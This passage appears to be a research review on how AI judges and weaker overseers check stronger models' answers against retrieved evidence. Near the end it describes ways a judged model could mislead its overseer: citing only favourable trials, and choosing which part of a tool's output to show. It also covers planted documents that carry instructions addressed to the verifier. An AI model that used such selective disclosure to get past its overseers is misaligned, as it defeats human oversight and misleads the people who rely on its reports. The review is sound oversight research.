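The categories don't prove what caused each error, because a page that the annotators never cited might also have settled the claim. Some of the last 20 errors, where the team counted the evidence as complete, may also have lacked the right passage. For AVeriTeC claims in the full archives, the team only required the packet to have a passage from every cited page, even if it was the wrong passage.

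On the Wikipedia claims, most of the loss had a different cause. The judge made the same number of errors in both runs on claims with annotated evidence. But on 65 claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small stores and 14 with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of the 65, the small store had contained nothing about the subject, so it was easy to see that evidence was lacking. Wikipedia had pages on the subject, and the judge then usually called the claim supported or refuted. The team didn't check whether any of these verdicts were justified.

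*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes evidence packets that are empty or irrelevant from those that cover the right subject but lack the deciding fact. A judge may recognise the first kind but still mistake the second for sufficient evidence. A test that uses only the first kind will therefore overestimate how well the judge withholds a verdict when it should.

Better searching would not have fixed the errors that arose after the judge had received complete evidence. In the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" to 33 claims for which the judge had all the evidence and the annotators had reached a verdict. The judge itself abstained on 15 of them. In one case, the evidence described a film as science fiction, but the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film.

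In the other 18 cases, the judge reached a verdict and an automatic check overruled it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another check, meant for claims about what someone had said, overruled a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, these checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

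### Searching again, or searching better

Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways of using extra searches to find evidence that the first search missed, working with the full collections. In one version, the model checked whether the packet was sufficient and, if not, wrote another query. In another, it planned a list of questions and searched for each. These changed accuracy by between −2 and +3 points, no more than the variation between repeated runs. A single search had failed to retrieve complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, even though the store contained it. The extra searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in each set.

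In a later run with less technical variation, the sufficiency check produced a gain of 1 to 4 points, still far too little to make up for the loss. An agent that chose its own searches scored 54.2% on 714 new Wikipedia claims, compared with 55.7% for a single search, and made nearly nine model calls per claim.

A stronger judge also had mixed results. Usmanova and colleagues let Opus request a second search with more passages, which it did for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the ClimateCheck claims. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck. SAGE gained from repeated searches, but it used Google and checked answers to general questions. A second query helps little if the search method is poor or the page isn't in the collection.

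Changing what the search engine indexes may help more. A sentence such as "It rose by 5% that year" is hard to find because it doesn't name its subject. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) used a language model to rewrite evidence sentences from fact-checking articles so that they made sense on their own. The share of relevant evidence that appeared in the first ten results rose from 21% to 36%, but nearly two-thirds was still missing.

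Returning more search results did little to help. When Badshah and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter judge nine results instead of three, the share of Llama-70B's answers it could judge within a 20% error limit barely changed on three question sets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA.

### Abstaining, and what it costs

A judge with poor evidence can also decline to give a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a judge by two numbers, the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases. Both matter because a judge can have a very low error rate if it decides almost no cases.

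Badshah and colleagues built a system that shows this trade-off. Its judge searches only when unsure and abstains if it remains unsure. The table shows the share of Llama-70B's answers that a 14-billion-parameter judge could settle with an error limit of 20%.

| Question set | Memory only | Memory, then search if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 84% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 12% | 51% |
| PopQA | 15% | 77% |
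| HotpotQA | 24% | 53% |

Search let the judge settle many more answers, but an overseer might reasonably want fewer than one in five verdicts to be wrong. When at most 5% of verdicts could be wrong, none of the four judges settled more than 17% of answers on TriviaQA, or more than 1% on the other datasets.

The second uncertainty check also catches some unhelpful searches. Search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases across the experiments. About three months later, many of the search results had changed, but the error rate stayed within the limit in the one pairing that the team retested.

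Besides labelled questions, this method needs access to the model's internal probabilities. Telling the judge to abstain when the evidence is insufficient would be simpler. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), this works well for small models when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested the misleading case by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Even without deliberate tampering, a search can have a similar effect if it returns a page with a mistake.

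Without good instructions or training, models often guess when the retrieved text isn't enough to answer a question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the text was enough. When it wasn't, every model tested gave wrong answers in many cases where it should have abstained.

Models can also err by withholding an answer that the evidence supports. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen model declined to answer 12% of the questions for which it had enough information. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence packets for 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Depending on the judge, the system returned "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of the claims, mostly because the judge itself abstained. Larger models were not consistently better. The team didn't trace the evidence in this test, so some of these packets may really have been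 insufficient.

### Falling back on memory

Instead of abstaining, a judge could ignore a bad packet and rely on what it knows. This needs a test that separates good packets from bad ones, and the AVeriTeC figures suggest how accurate the test would have to be. Suppose it passes every good packet but also lets through a share *e* of the bad ones, and that Opus answers from memory whenever a packet fails. Search then improves on memory alone only if

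*e* < *s*(*G* − *C*) / [(1 − *s*)(*C* − *B*)].

The test can let through at most 15% of the bad packets if half of all packets are good, and about 2% if only one in eight is. Even a perfect test would then raise Opus's accuracy less than a point above its claim-only score. Most of the benefit would come from avoiding the drop to 38.1%.

The judge's verdict is a poor test of whether the retrieved evidence was good. *Sufficient Context* found that models still answered many questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the evidence was good. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models' verdicts often stay the same after the supporting evidence is removed. Researchers can instead compare the retrieved evidence with annotated evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues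 did, but an overseer facing a new claim has no annotations.

In the system of Badshah and colleagues, the judge answers from memory first and searches only when it is unsure. This protects its confident verdicts from bad search results, but it also means that the judge never looks up a fact it confidently misremembers. If the stronger model has learned the same mistake, the judge will accept it.

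Falling back on memory works best for a judge that already knows most of the answers, as Opus does on AVeriTeC. An overseer that knows much less than the model it judges has little to fall back on, so when its search fails, it will usually do better to abstain and pass the answer to someone who can check it, if such a person exists.

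## Does a judge follow the evidence it is shown?

Even when a judge has retrieved the passage that settles a question, a correct verdict doesn't show that it used the passage, since it may have relied on memory. A better test is to keep the question and answer fixed, change the evidence, and check whether the verdict changes too.

### Judges that prefer their own memory

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on 13 judges, from 4-billion-parameter models to GPT-5. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a longer answer to grade against the reference. Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a wrong one, such as "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan" for the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that follows the reference should now accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". GPT-4o wrote the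 longer answers as instructed, so the test involves no stronger model that might know more than the judge.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Its verdicts after the swap were far from random, although guessing would have scored about the same, since half the answers deserved acceptance in each condition. The first three rows of this table show how idealised judges would behave after a swap, and the rest show real judges on SciQ.

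| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 100% | 0% |
| Follows its memory | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts only what matches both | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o rejected almost every answer, as if an answer had to match both the reference and what the model had learned in training. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the original answer more often than the one that matched the reference. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Size alone didn't help, since some larger Qwen models lost more accuracy than smaller ones.

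A judge that rejects a reference answer naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy disobeys its instructions but is right about the story. Rejecting the reference would also have helped with the faulty answer key that caused Astra's correct physics solutions to be marked wrong. But it leads to wrong judgments when the reference is right and the judge's memory is wrong.

Another of the team's tests comes closer to that case. It took questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The judge then lost almost no accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can grade answers but put their own knowledge first when it conflicts with the reference.

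More encouragingly, the judge did about as well on these questions with the original reference, which contradicted it, as with its own answer. Judges may hold weaker beliefs on questions they get wrong, and so be easier to correct. This fits the earlier finding that human-written references helped GPT-4o most on questions it couldn't answer.

Stronger models may still resist evidence more. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2's score dropped the most, by about 31 points between passages that agreed with its memory and passages that implausibly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake of following passages it was told to ignore. When told to answer from memory, it was right 89% of the time if the passage agreed with its memory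 and 34% if the passage plausibly contradicted it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worse in stronger judges, partly because GPT-5.2 had consistent beliefs about more of the questions than the other models. But they tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not judging answers, and GPT-5 did well as a judge with swapped references. Comparing an answer with a short reference is also simpler than answering from a passage full of implausible claims. It is therefore unclear whether stronger judges resist evidence more.

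The team's direct evidence about judging comes from a check of GPT-4o on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 among the annotators themselves. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to sand down the tooth and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want an overseer to object to that answer, but the judge's task was only to compare it with the reference.

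### Judges that follow the text too readily

A judge can also rely so heavily on one piece of text that it overlooks other evidence it is shown. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Judges checked answers that cited an out-of-date standard. They saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that said the new one replaced the old. The answers came from a template, so the judges were again not overseeing a model.

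Some judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was complete, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The team then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Both texts, no record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
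|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges missed 77 cases when the record read "in force", and in 75 of those they raised no objection of any kind. They also caught fewer cases when the record stated, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded, so false statements in the record weren't the only cause of the drop. The drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements.

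Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But a judge that trusts the record does little better than a simple lookup. Gemini caught 25 of the 48 outdated citations, and a lookup in the same incomplete record would have caught 24.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also increased false positives on standards that a later document had amended but not replaced. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such standards and Gemini flagged 6. Neither judge flagged any when also given the record, which was correct about these standards. With the warning added, the counts returned to 8 and 6. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two in each case.

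*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar dependence in judges that check AI agents' actions, such as whether an agent booking a rental car sends the right vehicle ID to the booking service. The judges were two decision models, Jev and CLM, and two ordinary language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B.

In one test, the correct value was in a list of eight entries, but the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters. Their AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 when the correct entry was near the top, and between 0.40 and 0.49 when it was at the end, where they couldn't see it. A judge that merely lacked information would score about 0.5. But when Ma and colleagues compared the hidden correct value with a visible wrong one, the AUC was only 0.27 to 0.40, because the judges preferred the value they could see.

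The team also gave the judges a written reference that named the correct value, then changed only that value to a wrong one. After this change, on two benchmarks whose wrong values were real models' mistakes, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. Gemini had shown a milder form of this when it rejected faithful sentences that a reference summary left out.

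### What decides whether memory or text wins

The judges that ignored references were tested on different kinds of question from those that followed them. A fact from a science exam may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but the model has no memorized answer for a vehicle ID returned by a search a minute ago. Lee and colleagues similarly found that swapped references caused little trouble on questions about fast-changing facts but much more on questions about facts that never change.

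The plausibility of the text also matters. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 49 points when the swapped reference was a random wrong answer, but by only 22 when it was a plausible one. GPT-5.2, told to answer from memory, was right 72% of the time against an implausible passage and 34% against a plausible one.

The authority that the prompt gives to a text also affects whether the judge follows it. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Gemini saw only the citations of 24 outdated standards and recognised 11 as outdated, so it probably remembered some of the replacements. In the main test, which used different standards, it caught only one of 24 when an official-looking record listed them as current. A plausible statement in an apparently reliable record can evidently override both the judge's memory and the other documents it has.

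A weaker overseer will often judge answers about facts it has never learned. That should make it more willing to accept evidence, which it must do for retrieval to help, but it will also have less knowledge with which to catch a plausible mistake in that evidence.

The prompt can change how closely a judge follows the reference. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points with random swaps but reduced it from 22 to 18 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

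Models trained to reason had mixed results. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the reasoning version lost 40 points and the ordinary version lost 44.

Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made the models they tested rely on it more when answering questions. This helps if the passage is right, but in their remaining errors, the models tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt.

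Letting judges report disagreement can also help. When Shah and colleagues gave judges the option to say that the record and the texts conflicted, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated standards that the record listed as current. Gemini had evidently detected many of the conflicts that it did not report without the option. The other three judges used the option three times or fewer.

The largest improvement came from having another model work out the answer first. In Ma and colleagues' method, a separate model reads the agent's full history and writes down the expected value and its source. The judge then compares the agent's value with this reference. In the test with the hidden entry, this raised the AUC from below 0.5 to at least 0.98 for all four judges.

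The reference also helped when nothing was hidden. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks such as travel bookings, Qwen3.8-27B had an AUC of 0.85 with the full history. Letting it reason before judging raised the AUC to 0.90, while giving it a reference without reasoning raised it to 0.96. The model writing the reference must not see the agent's value, because when it did, it named the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

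A weaker model can write a useful reference too. With a shortened history, Qwen3.8-27B's AUC on the same benchmark was 0.79. It rose to 0.89 with references by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and to 0.95 with its own. These tasks mostly involve finding a value in a long record, so a weaker model's references may be much less useful where working them out takes expertise.

### One-sided verdicts on two-sided evidence

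Sometimes the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) used 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified this for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96, even though "conflicting" was a permitted verdict.

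Xu calls this error Cherry-pick Override. Better searching wouldn't fix it, because the judges already had the annotators' evidence for both sides. Four newer judges, working separately, called the claims simply supported or refuted at these rates:

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on the 150 claims | One-sided verdicts after the judge had listed evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 13 of 37 |
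| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 27 of 58 |

The prompt used for the middle column strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with detailed criteria and three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four possible verdicts, the judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the claims.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. In about two-thirds of their one-sided verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed evidence for the other side, typically two items. An overseer who read only the verdict would not see that evidence.

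Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation that didn't mention their verdict, whether the evidence contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and quoted a passage for each side. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, it said yes only 7.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5's results were similar. The question worked less well for the other two judges, which often said no even about claims they had called conflicting.

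The obvious remedies helped only partly. Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three judges (GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 44 to 27) but increased Mistral's from 32 to 37. Setting a minimum confidence didn't work well because the panel was nearly as confident in its one-sided errors (0.90 on average) as in its correct verdicts (0.93).

Majority voting sometimes overruled a correct verdict. In 13 of the panel's 27 errors, one judge had declined to take a side but the other two outvoted it. Calling a claim conflicting whenever any judge did so reduced the panel's error rate from 19% to 10%, but also reduced its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

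Judges also took sides on 9% to 29% of a smaller set of 35 claims for which the evidence was insufficient, so the problem may be a general reluctance to withhold a verdict. The rates depend on labels that nobody has independently confirmed. Some of the one-sided verdicts may be defensible. For example, a reader could reasonably think "refuted" fairly summarizes the evidence on masks. The claims came from people, so the judges weren't overseeing a stronger model.

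### Claims that go further than their source

A claim can also be stronger than the evidence behind it. A source might say that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer citing it say that they were. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call the ability to notice this evidence-force calibration. They built 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one slightly overstates it. The overstated claim might turn an association into a cause, apply a trial in children to patients in general, or report a range of 1.5 to 2.0 as exactly 2.0. The sources are real and relevant, so a check for fabricated citations would miss the problem.

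The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. Each judge scored the two claims in a pair separately and passed only if it scored the accurate claim higher than the overstated one. When the prompt asked in general terms whether the passage supported the claim, the judges failed on 47.2% of pairs. A crude measure that counted the words a claim shared with its passage failed on only 32.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the word count, because ties count as failures and a judge with only three possible scores will often produce them.

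Asking judges whether the passage justified a claim that strong reduced the failure rate to 24.5%. The rate was the same whether or not the prompt listed the kinds of overstatement to look for. When the prompt instead listed irrelevant criteria, the judges failed on 50.9% of pairs, so the improvement came from asking about the claim's strength and not just from a more detailed prompt. The team chose passages that invite overstatement, so these rates don't show how often judges miss it in ordinary use.

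### Overall scores, and what counts as chance

Two broader benchmarks combine several of these skills. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses based on supplied documents. The judge should prefer the response that correctly answers or correctly declines to answer, with ties broken by faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness. It sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

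| Judge | Declining unanswerable questions | Faithful answers | Faithful summaries | Concise answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| o3-mini | 34.4% | 76.4% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 20.4% | 51.9% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 32.4% | 60.8% | 54.8% | 44.7% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% | 12.9% | 45.8% |
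| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 11.4% | 29.7% |

The overall scores also cover four categories not shown here. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did best of the 20 judges, with an overall score of 55.3%. That score understates how well it checked answers against documents, because it also counts preferring the more concise answer, at which most judges did worse than chance. On faithful summaries, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a specialised checker, scored 70.4%, well above o1.

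Many judges were poor at recognising when the documents didn't contain an answer. Skywork-70B, a model trained for judging, preferred the correct refusal only 11.2% of the time and usually chose an invented answer instead. Xu and colleagues suspect that training models as judges makes them favour responses with more substance.

The judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct choices. When only choices made on the intended criterion counted as correct, the judges' accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three.

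*Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduced REFLECT, a benchmark for judges of research agents, which search for evidence and write long reports. Each test paired an agent's original reasoning, tool use or report with a version containing one specific inserted error. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. None of the 14 judges did well in all three categories. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate for reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

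Ties count as failures, so a judge that guessed at random would succeed half the time only if it never gave a tie. If it gave equal scores to 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would succeed on 30%. These scores therefore don't mean that the judges did about as well as a coin toss. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning errors, most likely because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

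Some of the agents were smaller open models, such as Tongyi DeepResearch. The best judges were probably more capable than these agents but still missed many of the errors. According to *Time to REFLECT*, judges found more errors when they assessed individual steps or passages than when they scored a whole run or report at once.

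## What happens when the evidence was chosen to mislead?

Search results in the earlier tests were sometimes poor, but nobody had chosen them to fool the judge. An overseer can't count on that. Its options for dealing with misleading evidence depend on who controls the evidence. If the judged model picks its own citations, the judge can look for other documents. If an outsider plants pages for a search to find, the judge's own search may return them too. If a tool's output leaves something out, the judge may not be able to tell, even though nobody meant to mislead it.

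### When the judged model picks its citations

A citation can affect a judge that never reads the source. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, measured this effect with a benchmark called AuthorityBench. They took 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half true, and attached either a real citation or a fabricated one. Each citation gave only an author, a publication and a year. Seven models responded to the claims with and without the citations, and another model, which had the correct labels, marked each response right or wrong. The claims came from existing question sets, so the seven models weren't judging a stronger model.

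| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% |

Adding a fabricated citation to true claims raised the error rates of all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Adding a real citation also raised error rates for six of the seven. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 16 points with real citations and 20 with fabricated ones, so most of the effect came from the presence of a citation, whether real or fabricated.

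This result is hard to explain as deference to citations, because deferring to a citation for a true claim would give the right answer. Fabricated citations lowered the error rate on false claims by 6.5 points for Haiku and about 14 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so these models apparently became more likely to reject any claim with a citation, whether or not it was true. Haiku's balanced accuracy fell from about 0.75 to 0.71. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations increased errors on false claims by up to 5 points, which does look like deference.

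An invented article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. Errors were most common on general knowledge, where Haiku and Llama got about 77% of true claims wrong when the citation was fabricated. The comparison with real citations is weak for general knowledge because Khurana and colleagues had to take the real citations from other fields, so they didn't match the claims.

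People also respond to citations that don't support the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous models' answers to their own questions. Nearly all the models had web search. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations had nearly the same effect as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. At either value, an answer one unit ahead on the normalised citation count would win about 57% of otherwise even contests. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

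These are correlations, and answers with more citations may differ in other ways. They may be longer, for instance, and users also preferred longer answers. Users voted for the answer they liked better, which didn't require checking it. But an ordinary user deciding whether to believe a model is in much the same position.

Specialists may be harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but they also slightly preferred fewer citations overall. In a set of 169 comparisons, specialists, who could open the sources, penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Four open models judged the same answers without access to the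 sources and showed no comparable penalty.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair. Inserting wrong years or scrambling the words in titles made the model judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their pages, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. A judge can spot a scrambled title by reading it, but usually has to open a link to discover that it leads to the wrong document. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by Guiming Chen and colleagues that fake references sway both human and model judges.

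### True documents that mislead

Opening the citations exposes fake ones but not a biased selection of real ones. Suppose a model cites three trials as evidence that a drug works. All three were honest and the model reports them correctly, but it omits seven other trials that found no benefit.

Suppose a trial finds a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and the judge starts with even odds that the drug works. Each favourable trial multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The judge's conclusion depends on what it believes about the trials it can't see.

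| What the judge believes | Probability it gives that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Only the three cited trials exist | 95% |
| Ten trials exist, and the model cites every favourable one | 0.3% |
| Either three or ten trials exist, with equal probability, and the model cites every favourable one | 64% |

A judge that knows there were ten trials reaches the right conclusion without reading the seven that the model left out. It infers that they were unfavourable, since the model would otherwise have cited them.

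Economists have long studied this kind of inference. Suppose a seller has a report that grades a product from 1 to 5. The seller can hide the report but can't change it, and buyers know it exists. If buyers assume that a hidden grade is about 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 will show their reports. Buyers should then expect a hidden grade to be between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 will show theirs too. By the same reasoning, sellers with a 2 will show theirs, and only sellers with a 1 will have nothing to gain from doing so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this result in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the result holds when the seller can prove any true claim.

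The argument fails if some sellers have no report, because a silent seller may then not be hiding anything. Later work, including papers by Ronald Dye in 1985 and Hyun Song Shin in 2003, found that senders can hide bad evidence when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence they have and they can't prove they have disclosed it all. In the drug example, the judge that doesn't know whether there were three trials or ten is suspicious and reasons correctly, but still concludes that the drug probably works.

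A weaker overseer often won't know the literature well enough to tell what else the model could have cited. Even in the simple experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), where senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been shown unless they got repeated feedback. Someone overseeing a stronger model would rarely get such feedback, because somebody would first have to discover what the model had left out.

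### When an outsider plants the pages

An outsider can mislead a judge without controlling the judged model. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change the contents of documents, attacks that add documents to a collection and attacks that influence search results. In each case, a judge that chooses its own queries may still receive evidence that the attacker has manipulated.

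Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how verdicts change as the share of planted evidence rises. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life, drawn from fact-checkers, news outlets and official bodies. The verifier chooses one of six labels, which range from "true" to "false" and include "uncertain". It always sees three documents, and the team replaced none, one, two or all three with misleading ones.

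The paper tests two models with four ways of combining the evidence. The direct method asks for a single verdict. SAFE checks the claim fact by fact, RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The accuracies below are averages over four kinds of misleading document, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model and method | No planted documents | 1 of 3 planted | 2 of 3 planted | All planted |
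|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | 53% | 43% | 35% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS | 50% | 41% | 35% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE | 46% | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, STEEL | 53% | 40% | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 50% | 41% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 52% | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49% | 25% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 54% | 41% | 33% | 18% |

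When all the documents were planted, SAFE was right only 4% of the time. Guessing evenly among the six labels would be right about 17% of the time, so the documents must have led SAFE to wrong labels. Splitting a claim into facts offers little protection if the evidence for each fact is bad.

No method was best against every kind of planted document. STEEL performed best against documents containing instructions addressed to the model. With GPT-5.4, its accuracy fell from 54% to 43% when all three documents were of this kind, while the direct method's fell from 50% to 2%. But STEEL's accuracy fell to 6% when the documents were altered versions of real ones, the kind that reduced accuracy most on average.

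Some of the errors were near misses, such as calling a false claim "mostly false". One planted document cut the accuracy of RAFTS with GPT-5.4 from 52% to 18%, but a score that gives partial credit for nearby labels fell only from 83 to 65. *GPE* has no results for verifiers working from memory, so it doesn't show how much planted evidence it takes to make searching worse than not searching. The verifiers also weren't judging a stronger model.

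### When a tool leaves something out

A judge can be misled without an adversary. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that searches a historical archive. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returns at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant that reads this line may tell the user that the archive has only 20 documents from that year.

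Jeffries wrote ten false answers about totals like this one and showed each to three verifier models with the tool's output. The verifiers accepted the false totals in all 30 verdicts when the output didn't indicate that the list was incomplete, and rejected them in all 30 when it did. The results were the same for searches that had covered only part of a document and for page numbers that were only estimates.

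As in the second-floor case, greater skill wouldn't have helped, because the shorter output would have looked the same if the archive really held only 20 such documents.

Restoring the missing facts may not be enough if the verifier is asked the wrong question. Jeffries had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted them.

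| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier that checks only for faithfulness to the tool's output may reasonably ignore facts that the assistant never saw.

The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and agents often gave a document number when the user had asked for a scan number. Labelling the numbers made the output clearer, but verifiers still accepted this mistake in 14 of 30 verdicts, down from 18. Jeffries concludes that the software itself should check such numbers.

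The cases came from known faults in one system, so they don't show how common such omissions are. The verifiers came from the same companies as the agents, so there was probably no large capability gap between them. The omissions were accidental, but a stronger model could create the same problem on purpose if it could choose which part of a tool's output to show its overseer.

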